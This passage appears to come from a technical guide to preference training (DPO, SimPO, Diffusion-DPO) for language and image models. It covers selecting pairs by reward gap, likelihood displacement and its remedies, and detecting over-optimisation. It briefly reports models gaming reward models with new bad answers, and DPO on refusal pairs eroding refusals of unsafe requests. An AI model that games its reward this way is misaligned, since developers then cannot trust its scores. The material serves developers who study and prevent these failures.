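| Nearest μ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| Nearest μ + σ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| Nearest μ + 2σ | 28.4% | – |

Xiao and colleagues recommend taking the rejected answer from μ − 2σ, but the table shows that any rejected answer between μ − 2σ and the mean worked well when paired with the best answer. Results got much worse when the two answers were close in quality or when the rejected answer was the worst of all.

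Xiao and colleagues suggest that extreme gaps saturate the loss and lead to overfitting. Their derivation puts the reward model's gap inside the logistic function, but DPO's loss contains the learned margin, which starts at 0 for every pair, whatever its reward gap. Their results also count against gap size as the main cause. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 400 answers lies near μ + 3σ and the worst near μ − 3σ. Pairing the best answer with one at μ − 2σ scored 49.1%, while pairing an answer at μ + 2σ with the worst scored 39.4%, although both gaps are about 5σ. The worst of 400 answers may be a rare failure that is easy to recognise, so the model may learn little from it about its usual mistakes. Best-against-worst pairs also gave the lowest training loss of the six datasets whose loss Xiao and colleagues compared, which fits this explanation.

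With fewer samples, a developer can't estimate μ − 2σ well. Xiao and colleagues instead take the worst of five random answers as the rejected one and the best of all N as the preferred one. The worst of five normally distributed scores averages μ − 1.2σ, not μ − 2σ, but both points are on the plateau. With this rule, performance rose on all four models as N grew from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop on Llama 3 8B Instruct between 100 and 200.

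The gain takes a lot of compute. In Xiao and colleagues' runs, DPO reached 49.1% with 400 answers per prompt and the rejected answer near μ − 2σ, compared with 45.2% with five answers. Meng and colleagues had already reported 48.2% for DPO with five answers per prompt and the same reward model.

### How best-of-N data inflate the reward

A larger N also changes the reward that the pairs imply. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, derive the reward function that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss on such data. In the simplest case, the preferred answer is the best of N and the rejected answer is a separate random draw. Let F(y) be the share of the model's answers that score no higher than y. If no single answer is very likely, the reward difference between answers A and B is

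(N − 1) × ln[F(A)/F(B)]

Suppose A is at the 90th percentile and B at the median. The difference is 0.59 at N = 2 and 8.8 at N = 16, although neither answer has changed. A target margin causes the same kind of inflation, but here it comes from how the developer built the pairs. When the rejected answer is the worst of the same N, the difference has no finite limit, because every label follows the true ranking, as it would with unanimous annotators.

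With wider margins, the learned reward can contain larger errors before it puts two answers in the wrong order. But as N grows, the comparisons concentrate on the extremes, so the data contain less information about answers of middling quality. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when generating answers is the main cost.

In the UltraFeedback experiment, 2,048 pairs at N = 16 gave the same reward-model accuracy as 8,192 pairs at N = 2. The N = 2 dataset needed four times as many labels but half as many generated answers. On synthetic data with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points, but this reversal did not appear on UltraFeedback. These experiments measured only the accuracy of reward models, so they don't show how N affects the answers of a model trained directly on the pairs.

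### When a larger gap improves only some qualities

A single score can hide losses in qualities it doesn't measure. In *MR-FLOWDPO*, Ziv, Chen and colleagues (2025) selected pairs of music clips using scores for production quality, match to the text prompt and musical consistency. They varied the reward gap from the 25th to the 95th percentile of all gaps. They measured rhythmic stability as the standard deviation of tempo estimates from successive 3.33-second windows, so lower values are better.

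| Gap percentile | Production quality | Text match | Variation in tempo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.58 | 0.33 | 7.77 |
| 25th | 7.95 | 0.36 | 6.55 |
| 50th | 7.99 | 0.36 | 6.95 |
| 75th | 8.03 | 0.36 | 7.14 |
| 95th | 8.07 | 0.38 | 7.45 |

Larger gaps improved production quality and text match, but tempo variation fell by only about 4%, compared with about 15% for smaller gaps. Ziv and colleagues suspect that the production and text scores dominated training. They used these same two scores to select the pairs and measure the results, so the gains in those scores are weaker evidence than the change in tempo variation, which they didn't use directly in selection.

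To address this, they require a gap above the 95th percentile on one score and above the median on each of the other two. In a separate comparison, this rule raised production quality from 7.99 to 8.26, cut tempo variation from 6.84 to 6.00, and left text match unchanged. In a study of 100 prompts, listeners preferred the full method to the 1-billion-parameter model it started from, with a net win rate of 17 points (±10). That study did not compare gap sizes.

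### The case for small gaps

The argument for small gaps is that a model learns most from hard pairs. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, rank pairs by the learned margin of a separate model already trained on preferences, and keep the 10% with the smallest margins. Their "reward gap" is therefore a language model's own score. They argue that small margins produce large gradients, since DPO's weight on a pair is proportional to σ(−margin).

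This argument has two weaknesses. The weight depends on the margin under the model being trained, not under the model that selected the data. The method also ranks pairs by signed margin, so it picks the most negative first. If more than a tenth of the pairs have negative margins, the selecting model contradicts the label on every pair in the subset.

Qi and colleagues nevertheless found small gains when they trained an 8B Tulu 3 model with DPO. On four datasets, their subset beat a random tenth of the data by 0.9 to 1.3 points of length-controlled win rate. Each difference is within the run-to-run variation of 1.4 points that Cho and colleagues measured on another model, but all four favour the subset. The subset also matched or beat the full datasets, except on UltraFeedback, where it trailed by 0.03 points.

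This result conflicts with the table from *Less is More*, in which training on the UltraFeedback pairs with the most negative learned margins gave a win rate of 37%, against 83% for random pairs. *Less is More* used a more extreme subset, 3% of the data, and a weaker model to select it, but neither study tested whether these differences explain the conflict. Until someone does, keeping negative-margin pairs without reading a sample of them is risky.

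In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) keep small-gap pairs but train on them differently. When they ran DPO on equal-sized subsets of UltraFeedback, they too got better results from pairs with larger rating gaps. Their method, MixDPO, therefore runs DPO on the pairs with a rating gap of at least 0.5, starting with the largest gaps. It then uses the preferred answers from the remaining 7,387 pairs for supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of those answers without pushing down the probability of the rejected ones.

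On Llama 3 8B, MixDPO had a length-controlled win rate of 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for DPO, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. But its Arena-Hard win rate was lower, at 16.6% compared with 20.4%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 lowered the length-controlled win rate to 6.5%, and at 1.5 it was 3.8%, almost the same as before preference training. So small-gap pairs can contain useful answers, but the evidence supports using only a few of them this way.

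How many pairs to remove is less clear. Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *RMO*, again measured margins with the model's own scores. They removed pairs whose margin was negative under the starting model and fell further after training on all the data, along with some pairs whose margin stayed small. On Llama 3.2 1B, the win rate rose until they had removed about 10% of the pairs and then declined. Deng, Zhong and colleagues' rule was to keep only a tenth, but Ru and colleagues started with only about 8,000 pairs, so both studies ended up with roughly 6,000 to 7,000. The number of good pairs left may therefore matter more than the share removed. Ru and colleagues' printed formula for the probability of keeping a pair has the wrong sign, so a filter that used it as printed would keep the small margins and drop the large ones.

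### Comparing the gap with what the model has learned

Huang and colleagues combine the preference for a large reward gap with the preference for a small learned margin. At the exact optimum the two quantities are equal, so the difference between them indicates how much a pair still has to teach the model. They call this difference the alignment potential:

alignment potential = |reward gap| − |learned margin|

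The learned margin here uses SimPO's reward. The table applies the formula to the sky pair at β = 2 and to the pair from Huang and colleagues' dataset on which the reward model and language model disagreed.

| Pair | Reward gap | Learned margin | Alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky pair before training | 3 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Sky pair after training | 3 | 1.33 | 1.7 |
| Disputed pair | 6.2 | −5.5 | 0.7 |

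The dataset's average potential is about 1.3, so the rule ranks the sky pair high and the disputed pair low. Without the absolute values, the disputed pair would score 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7 and rank near the top, even though its label is wrong. GPT-4 also agreed with the reward model's labels more often on pairs selected with the absolute values than on those selected without them.

Because the formula uses absolute values, a pair with a learned margin of +5.5 would also score 0.7. The formula therefore treats a pair the language model has already learned like one it ranks in the opposite order. When the reward model is right and the language model is wrong, the rule discards pairs that could correct the mistake.

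The ranking also depends on β. At β = 10, the sky pair's learned margin after training would be 6.7 and its potential −3.7. With a very small β the rule selects by reward gap alone, and with a very large β it selects by learned margin alone. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that users have to tune β.

Training on the top 40% of pairs by alignment potential beat training on a random 40% by 2.5 points of length-controlled win rate on Llama 3 8B and 6.2 points on Gemma 2 9B. It also beat selection by either component alone. Huang and colleagues also added 10,000 selected pairs, built from new prompts, to an initial 10,000. With SimPO on Llama 3 8B, this gave 43.8%, compared with 35.8% for adding 10,000 unselected UltraFeedback pairs. With DPO the difference almost disappeared (42.8% against 42.7%), so the benefit of selecting pairs this way depends on the loss.

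### A selection procedure

1. **Build or score the pairs.** For new data, sample at least five answers per prompt from the model about to be trained. Use the best answer as the preferred one and the worst of five as the rejected one, even if more samples are available. For existing data, score both outputs and subtract the rejected output's score from the preferred output's, so that a negative gap reveals a disputed label.
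2. **Inspect the extremes.** Read about 50 pairs with the most negative gaps, 50 near zero and 50 with the largest. Relabel or remove wrong labels, and replace rejected outputs that are merely broken, such as answers cut off halfway.
3. **Get a second opinion.** Score the pairs with another reward model and give low priority to those on which the two disagree. If several qualities matter, score each one separately and check that the preferred output isn't winning on one by losing on another. Compare lengths too, since a scorer that favours long answers will fill the dataset with long preferred outputs.
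4. **Remove a little first.** Drop the tenth of the pairs with the smallest gaps, then try a stricter cut if several thousand pairs would remain. Alignment potential is worth trying at this stage if there is enough compute to tune its β.
5. **Train the controls.** Compare the selected subset with a random subset of the same size and with the full dataset. Use the same number of training steps for all three, and tune the learning rate for each.
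6. **Use a different judge.** The model that selected the pairs should not decide whether the selection worked. In Pukdee and colleagues' UltraFeedback test, for example, the same reward model chose the pairs and labelled the test set, so the accuracy shows how well the new model copied that scorer. If the selecting model's ratings rise but an independent judge or a small human comparison finds no improvement, go back to the random subset or the full dataset, whichever did better with the independent judge.

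## Checking that preferred outputs improve as the margin grows

The learned margin can grow because the preferred output becomes more likely, the rejected output becomes less likely, or both become less likely but the rejected output's probability falls faster. A plot of the margin looks the same in all three cases, although in the last the model may be getting worse at producing both outputs.

### Log the two sides separately

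After training, the sky pair had a learned margin of 1.5, because its preferred answer had gained 5 nats of log-probability and its rejected answer had lost 10. Other changes give the same margin at β = 0.1:

| Change in preferred answer | Change in rejected answer | Reward of preferred answer | Reward of rejected answer | Learned margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +15 | 0 | +1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| +5 | −10 | +0.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 |
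| 0 | −15 | 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| −5 | −20 | −0.5 | −2.0 | 1.5 |

In every row, the DPO loss is 0.20 and reward accuracy counts the pair as correct, so these cases look the same on both metrics. The developer has to plot the two implicit rewards separately, which the TRL library already records as "rewards/chosen" and "rewards/rejected". Both start at zero, and a negative "rewards/chosen" means that the model now gives the preferred answers less probability than the reference model does. For a method without a reference model, such as SimPO, the developer can record the log-probabilities before the first training step and subtract them from later readings.

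Held-out pairs are a better test than training pairs, which the model may memorise. The average preferred reward can also hide sharp falls on some pairs behind gains on others, so it helps to record the share of pairs whose preferred reward is below zero.

For images, the two quantities are the reference model's denoising error minus the trained model's, computed separately for the preferred and rejected images. Denoising error varies a lot with the noise level and the noise sample, so every measurement should use the same images, noise levels and noise samples.

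### How one training step can worsen both outputs

Suppose that an image generator has only two adjustable parameters. The gradient of its error on the preferred image is a = (1, 0), so that error rises with the first parameter and doesn't depend on the second. The gradient of its error on the rejected image is b = (2, 1). Diffusion-DPO tries to lower the first error and raise the second, so a step of size η moves the parameters by

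−η(a − b) = −η[(1, 0) − (2, 1)] = η(1, 1)

The change in each error is the dot product of its gradient with this movement:

- preferred image: (1, 0) · η(1, 1) = η
- rejected image: (2, 1) · η(1, 1) = 3η

The errors on the preferred and rejected images both rise, but the gap between them grows by 2η, so the loss falls. The two gradients point partly in the same direction, so a change that raises the error on the rejected image also raises it on the preferred one. The rejected image's gradient is larger, so it dominates the step.

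A target margin γ can't stop the preferred image from getting worse as the margin m grows. For a single pair, γ affects only the weight σ(γ − m), which multiplies both gradients equally. Raising γ therefore makes the step longer, and the preferred image gets worse faster.

Reducing the weight of the rejected gradient does help. If that weight is λ, the parameters move by −η(a − λb), and the preferred error changes by

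−η(‖a‖² − λ·a·b)

Here ‖a‖² is the squared length of the preferred gradient and a·b is the dot product of the two gradients. When a·b is positive, the preferred error does not rise as long as

λ ≤ ‖a‖² / (a·b)

In the example, ‖a‖² = 1 and a·b = 2, so the limit is 0.5. At that weight the parameters move by η(0, 0.5), which leaves the preferred error unchanged and raises the rejected error by 0.5η. When a·b is zero or negative, no limit is needed, because raising the rejected error does not raise the preferred one. Fu and colleagues derived this limit and based their method, Diffusion-SDPO, on it.

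The same formula gives the result for other weights:

| Weight λ of the rejected gradient | Change in preferred error | Change in rejected error | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Diffusion-DPO) | +η | +3η | +2η |
| 0.5 (the bound) | 0 | +0.5η | +0.5η |
| 0.4 | −0.2η | 0 | +0.2η |
| 0.2 | −0.6η | −η | −0.4η |
| 0 (plain fine-tuning) | −η | −2η | −η |

The preferred image improves and the margin grows only when λ is between a third and a half. Below a third, the preferred image improves faster, but the margin shrinks because the rejected image improves even more. The margin can therefore shrink while outputs improve, or grow while they get worse.

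### From the bound to a working method

Calculating the exact bound requires the full gradients of both errors with respect to every parameter of the network. Fu and colleagues use the gradients with respect to the network's output instead. For a model that predicts noise, these are just the differences between predicted and actual noise, which the loss already needs. With g(A) and g(B) for the output gradients of the preferred and rejected images, the weight is

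λ = (1 − μ)·‖g(A)‖² / [g(A)·g(B)]

The slack μ, between 0 and 1, is a safety factor that allows for the difference between the two kinds of gradient. Fu and colleagues also cap λ at 1 and set it to 1 when the dot product is not positive.

With the approximation, a training step on Stable Diffusion 1.5 took 184 seconds, compared with 183 seconds for ordinary Diffusion-DPO and 314 seconds with full parameter gradients. The two ways of calculating λ gave almost identical scores, but only after Fu and colleagues had chosen a suitable μ for each.

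The slack therefore needs tuning. Fu and colleagues used 0.9 for Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 0.6 on its larger successor SDXL, and 0.99 on the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1-dev. A slack of 0.9 would reduce the limit in the example from 0.5 to 0.05, making training close to plain fine-tuning on the preferred image. Fu and colleagues suggest raising the slack if the preferred error drifts upwards or oscillates, and lowering it slightly if the preferred error is stable but the margin stops growing.

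### What the safeguard changed in image generators

In Fu and colleagues' runs on Stable Diffusion 1.5, ordinary Diffusion-DPO behaved like the two-gradient example. The preferred and rejected errors both rose over 2,000 steps while the margin kept growing, and the sample images became oversaturated and distorted. With the safeguard, the preferred error fell early and stayed low. The rejected error fell by less, so the margin still grew before levelling off.

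The following table gives ImageReward scores on the HPS v2 prompts.

| Training | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Plain fine-tuning on preferred images | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.17 | 1.02 |
| Diffusion-DPO with the safeguard | 0.62 | 1.03 |

The gain over Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is large, but plain fine-tuning beat the safeguarded model in 6 of 15 comparisons across five scorers and three sets of prompts, including ImageReward on all three sets. Most of the gain may therefore come from limiting the damage done by the rejected images, rather than from learning more from the comparison between preferred and rejected images. The Diffusion-DPO and safeguarded runs are also not strictly matched, because Fu and colleagues evaluated published weights for the baselines wherever these existed.

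SDXL scored lower after plain fine-tuning than before it in all 15 comparisons. This is probably because fine-tuning pulls a model towards its training images, which helps a weak generator but harms one that already produces better images than those in the dataset. Fine-tuning minimises the error on the preferred images, yet the scores still fell, so a low error on those images is not a sufficient goal.

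The safeguard's gains on SDXL were small. Averaged over the five scorers, the safeguarded model won 55% of comparisons with Diffusion-DPO on SDXL, compared with 68% on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its aesthetic score on SDXL was slightly lower than Diffusion-DPO's for all three sets of prompts.

Fu and colleagues also trained Ovis-U1, a 3.6-billion-parameter model that generates and edits images, on about 33,000 pairs. Diffusion-DPO barely changed its scores, which went from 0.2986 to 0.2997 on HPS v2 and from 6.42 to 6.43 on the editing benchmark GEdit-EN. With the safeguard, the scores were 0.3082 and 6.60.

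The most dramatic result came from FLUX.1-dev, where Diffusion-DPO at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ lowered ImageReward from 0.99 to −0.78. The score on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the requested objects, fell from 0.66 to 0.23. With the safeguard and the same learning rate, the scores rose to 1.11 and 0.71. Running Diffusion-DPO at 10⁻⁷ also prevented the collapse but left the model almost unchanged. Fu and colleagues tried no learning rate in the hundredfold range between these two, so a well-tuned Diffusion-DPO run might have achieved some of the gain.

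On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the safeguard's lead over Diffusion-DPO grew with longer training. Diffusion-DPO's PickScore and HPS v2 scores rose early, then levelled off or fell, while the safeguarded model's scores kept rising and settled at a higher level. Diffusion-DPO's early rise is a reason not to stop a run as soon as the preferred error goes up. Its images beat the original model's in 67% of comparisons, although its preferred error rose during training.

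A later test by other researchers found a more mixed benefit. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, compared several methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their scores for the untrained model differ from Fu and colleagues', so only comparisons within their own table are meaningful:

| ImageReward on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | HPS v2 prompts | PartiPrompts | Pick-a-Pic prompts |
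|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Diffusion-DPO with the safeguard | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

Wang and colleagues tested the safeguard as a rival to their own method. It helped on all three sets, but much less on the HPS v2 prompts than Fu and colleagues had found. It beat fine-tuning on the other two sets, where Fu and colleagues had found that fine-tuning did better. Wang and colleagues also tracked the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much a collection of generated images differs from a collection of real ones. It got worse during training even with the safeguard, though less than with Diffusion-DPO.

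The safeguard's mathematical guarantee covers only the first-order effect of a small step, so the preferred error can still rise if the step is large or the loss curves sharply. The guarantee also applies to the exact parameter gradients, not to the output gradients, which take less compute. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation can be noisy or biased. The derivation considers one pair and a plain gradient step, whereas real training averages many pairs and usually rescales the gradient with Adam. A developer who uses the method therefore still needs to log the preferred error.

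### Likelihood displacement in language models

Language models have the same problem, with falling log-probability in place of rising error. Researchers studied it closely in 2024, on models that are now old. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, called the cause gradient entanglement, because the change in each answer's probability depends on the other answer's gradient. Let a and b now be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. After one DPO step,

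change in log p(A) ≈ C·(‖a‖² − a·b)

change in log p(B) ≈ C·(a·b − ‖b‖²)

where C is the step size times β·σ(−m). The sum of the squared lengths is never less than 2·a·b, so the margin cannot shrink to first order. The individual probabilities can move in three ways:

| Size of a·b | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Less than both ‖a‖² and ‖b‖² | Rises | Falls |
| Between them, with ‖b‖² larger | Falls | Falls further |
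| Between them, with ‖a‖² larger | Rises further | Rises |

The gradients (1, 0) and (2, 1) belong in the middle row, since ‖a‖² = 1, a·b = 2 and ‖b‖² = 5. Yuan and colleagues found that this pattern often occurred in practice, because the rejected gradient tended to be longer. The last row matters when the aim is to stop a model from producing a dangerous answer, because the margin can grow while that answer becomes more likely.

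The dot product tends to be large when two answers share much of their wording. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short messages. The preferred answer became more likely when the answers were single words, "Positive" and "Negative", but less likely when both continued with the same words, such as "sentiment based on my judgement". Longer shared endings made the fall larger. DPO lowers the probability of the shared words in the rejected answer, and because the model predicts them from almost the same context in the preferred answer, their probability falls there too.

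#### When the probability goes to the opposite answer

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term "likelihood displacement" for when the probability of preferred answers falls while the preference loss improves. They call the displacement benign if the probability moves to equally good answers and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

In one experiment, training OLMo 1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs that each used a different prompt. "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability. A language model scores each possible next word by comparing its internal state with a vector for that word. The training step moves the state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Subtracting two similar vectors removes much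 of the meaning they share, so moving in the remaining direction can raise the score of "Yes".

This result differs from that of Yuan and colleagues, who proved that a single-word pair behaves as intended if training changes only the last layer of the network. Razin and colleagues also let the internal state change, which is closer to real training. They found similar falls with IPO, so a finite target for the margin did not prevent the problem.

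The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues gave Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct a set of unsafe requests from the benchmark SORRY-Bench and sampled two answers to each. They labelled refusals as preferred over compliant answers, and used a reward model to choose between two answers of the same type. Both models already refused most of the requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. DPO then pushed down one refusal in favour of another:

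| Refusal rate on the training prompts | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

The refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The training data did not reward helpfulness, so the fall did not come from the usual trade-off between refusing and helping.

Razin and colleagues defined a similarity score called CHES to find the responsible pairs. It has the form a·b − ‖a‖², but uses sums of the model's internal states over each answer in place of the gradients, so one pass through the data is enough to calculate it. They trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The preferred answers lost more probability in sets with higher scores and gained probability in sets with low scores. Edit distance, which counts differences in wording, did not predict the losses.

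Filtering by this score prevented the loss of refusals. Razin and colleagues kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, after correcting for answer length, and the refusal rate rose. Keeping up to 15% worked similarly, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more. So for safety data, a pair that contrasts a refusal with a compliant answer is much more useful than one that ranks two refusals.

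#### Findings from 2026

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a significant part of the displacement to a small number of outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply. Adding a loss term that counteracts these drops kept the likelihood of the preferred answers about the same under DPO. When that likelihood falls, the per-token changes in a few answers are therefore worth looking at, because a fall spread evenly over an answer may have a different cause from one concentrated in three or four tokens.

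*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for the drift. DPO is supposed to penalise departures from the reference model over all possible answers, but the paper proves that the same loss follows from a penalty that covers only the answers in the dataset. With that weaker penalty, every optimum cuts the probability of each answer in a pair to at most 1/e (about 37%) of its reference value, provided that some answer outside the dataset earns at least as high a reward. The proof describes optima and doesn't show how far these probabilities will fall in a real run.

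### When a falling likelihood signals harm

A fall in the likelihood of preferred answers is often harmless. In the SimPO runs described earlier, answers improved for a while as that likelihood fell. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO and similar methods have improved general instruction following, which suggests that the fall is often harmless there.

An open-ended question has many good answers, and the dataset contains only one or two of them. If the preferred answer about air molecules scattering blue light loses probability to a clearer explanation of scattering, the model has improved. The log shows only the drop in the preferred answer's probability because it does not include the new answer.

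The fall is more likely to be harmful in these situations:

- **Few answers are acceptable.** In mathematics, most of the alternatives to a correct answer are wrong. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO tended to weaken mathematics and reasoning, and connects this with displacement. Refusals of unsafe requests carry a similar risk.
- **The preferred answers are already close to ideal.** Yuan and colleagues give the examples of answers written by people as demonstrations and answers from a stronger model that a smaller one should imitate. Here the developer wants the model to produce these answers, so losing them is a direct failure.
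- **The two answers are nearly the same.** The shared wording or meaning then loses probability along with the rejected answer.
- **The fall continues after the outputs have stopped improving.** More training then only widens the margin.

Pipano and colleagues, who propose the SquaredPO method, give an example of the last situation. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the trained model's summaries with the original model's.

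| Passes through the data | DPO's win rate over the original model | SquaredPO's win rate over the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

DPO's win rate was highest after the first pass, when preferred summaries had already lost probability. A developer who stopped training as soon as that probability fell would have missed this small improvement. But 99.63% of the preferred summaries that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in each of the next three, while the model became clearly worse than it had been before training.

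No fixed drop in likelihood separates harmless from harmful displacement, so the developer has to check samples as well as the log. When the likelihood of the preferred answers falls, the developer should generate new answers to the held-out prompts and see what has replaced the old ones. For mathematics, this means checking the share of correct answers, and for safety training, the refusal rate. The run can continue if an independent judge still finds improvement. Otherwise, an earlier checkpoint is safer, and a plot of win rate against KL divergence can help locate it.

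### Comparing the remedies

Most remedies give the preferred gradient more weight relative to the rejected one. In the two-gradient example, the preferred gradient must have at least twice the weight of the rejected one to keep the preferred output from getting worse. The remedies differ in how they set this ratio and when they apply it.

#### DPO-Positive

DPO-Positive, introduced in 2024 by Pal and colleagues, adds a penalty only when the preferred answer has become less likely than it was under the reference model. In the form Yuan and colleagues give, with κ for the strength of the penalty,

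loss = −log σ( m − κ·max(0, log p₀(A) − log p(A)) )

In the version of the sky pair where the preferred answer lost 5 nats and the rejected answer lost 20, the learned margin is 1.5 and the DPO loss is only 0.20. With κ = 1, the penalty lowers the expression inside σ to 1.5 − 5 = −3.5 and raises the loss to 3.5. While the penalty is active, the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability has a weight of β + κ, compared with β for the rejected answer's, a ratio of 11 to 1 at β = 0.1. Once the preferred answer regains its original probability, the loss is ordinary DPO again, so the penalty can resist a fall in that probability but doesn't reward a rise above the starting point. The abbreviation DPOP is ambiguous, because *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) uses it for an unrelated method.

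#### An added likelihood term

A developer can instead add −α·log p(A) to the loss, which rewards the model for making the preferred answer more likely throughout training. SLiC-HF's last term does this when y is the preferred answer. The ratio of the preferred weight to the rejected one is then

1 + α / [β·σ(γ − m)]

This ratio depends on the target margin γ. With β = 0.1, α = 0.02 and a learned margin of 1.5, it is 2.1 at γ = 0, just enough to keep the preferred output from getting worse in the two-gradient example. At γ = 3 it is only 1.2, and the preferred output would get worse. Anyone who raises γ should therefore retune α. The ratio in DPO-Positive does not depend on γ.

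In Yuan and colleagues' runs on Reddit summaries, preferred answers became more likely under all four methods that directly support their likelihood, including SLiC-HF and DPO-Positive. Razin and colleagues found that adding a likelihood term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering out pairs with similar answers raised refusal rates more. The term also trains the model to copy the preferred answers, which is a drawback when they are mediocre.

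MixDPO, described in the previous section, reduces this drawback by applying the likelihood term only to pairs with a small reward gap, where DPO is most likely to cause displacement. Pang and colleagues report that MixDPO achieves a length-controlled win rate of 29.5% on Llama 3 8B Instruct, compared with 19.5% for DPO and 24.7% for SimPO.

#### MaPO

MaPO (margin-aware preference optimization) is a method for image generators. Fu and colleagues describe it as giving the preferred image a fixed weight and dropping the reference model, which saves memory and about a tenth of the training time. They argue that without a reference model it has less control over the absolute error. In their tests, it did poorly on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but had the highest aesthetic score of all the methods on SDXL, on all three sets of prompts.

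#### Scaling the rejected gradient

Diffusion-SDPO leaves the preferred gradient unchanged and shrinks the rejected one by an amount that varies from pair to pair. A simpler version uses the same λ throughout training. Yuan and colleagues instead propose dividing each gradient by its length. In the two-gradient example, this is equivalent to setting λ = 1/√5 ≈ 0.45. With that value, the preferred error falls, the rejected error rises and the margin grows.

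Fu and colleagues compared several of the remedies on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the HPS v2 prompts:

| Training | PickScore | HPS v2 | ImageReward | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2131 | 0.2743 | 0.17 | 183 |
| MaPO | 0.2124 | 0.2760 | 0.33 | 162 |
| DPO-Positive | 0.2144 | 0.2780 | 0.37 | 187 |
| Rejected gradient scaled by a constant | 0.2158 | 0.2803 | – | 183 |
| Rejected gradient scaled for each pair | 0.2174 | 0.2827 | 0.62 | 184 |
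| Plain fine-tuning | 0.2168 | 0.2838 | 0.66 | – |

A constant weight gave more than half of the full method's improvement over Diffusion-DPO on both PickScore and HPS v2. Fu and colleagues developed and tuned the method that the ranking favours, and they had to write their own versions of MaPO and DPO-Positive for this model. DPO-Positive was designed for language models.

#### Changing the loss itself

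Pipano and colleagues' method, SquaredPO, divides β for each answer by the ratio of the answer's current probability to its reference probability, without adding an extra penalty. If the preferred answer falls to half its reference probability, its β doubles, which strengthens the pull back towards the reference model. Under SquaredPO, 4.21% of the preferred summaries that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it afterwards, compared with 99.63% under DPO.

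But SquaredPO's summaries were hardly better than the original model's at any point. Both methods also used a β of 0.01, at which DPO needs a difference of 300 nats to reach a learned margin of 3, whereas SquaredPO reaches it when the rejected answer alone loses about 4.3 nats. Some of SquaredPO's stability may therefore come from changing the model much less, and DPO with a larger β would be a fairer comparison.

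#### Choosing between them

For language models, removing pairs whose two answers are nearly equivalent is a good first step, since it addresses the cause and leaves the loss unchanged. If the probability of the preferred answers still falls and the samples get worse, DPO-Positive is a good choice for data whose preferred answers are merely acceptable, because it penalises a preferred answer only when its probability is below its starting value. An added likelihood term suits answers that the model should reproduce, such as correct solutions.

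For image generators, scaling the rejected gradient, as Diffusion-SDPO does, adds almost no computation and did better than MaPO and DPO-Positive in Fu and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Wang and colleagues propose a stronger method, APO, which penalises prediction errors more heavily in the directions where the reference model is most sensitive. In their own tests, APO scored higher than Diffusion-SDPO on all three sets of prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and won 55% to 58% of comparisons with it on SDXL. Any comparison should also include plain fine-tuning on the preferred images, which doesn't require tuning λ or μ. If fine-tuning does as well, as it nearly did on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the rejected images are adding little and the developer can do without a margin.

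## Detecting over-optimisation and deciding when to stop

Preference training usually improves a model for a while and then makes it worse, sometimes during the first pass through the data. The learned margin can keep growing throughout, so it doesn't show when the improvement ended. To find that point, a developer has to judge fresh outputs at regular intervals and measure how far the model has moved from the reference model.

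### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Over-optimisation against a separate reward model happens when the language model produces new, bad answers that get high scores because they are unlike anything in the reward model's training data. DPO never scores new answers during training, but its models deteriorate in much the same way.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, attribute this to how little the pairs constrain the implicit reward. Their dataset of 92,000 pairs constrains at most that many differences in implicit reward, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10²³⁵ texts of 50 tokens. When the paired outputs lose probability, it goes to texts without labels, as described earlier.

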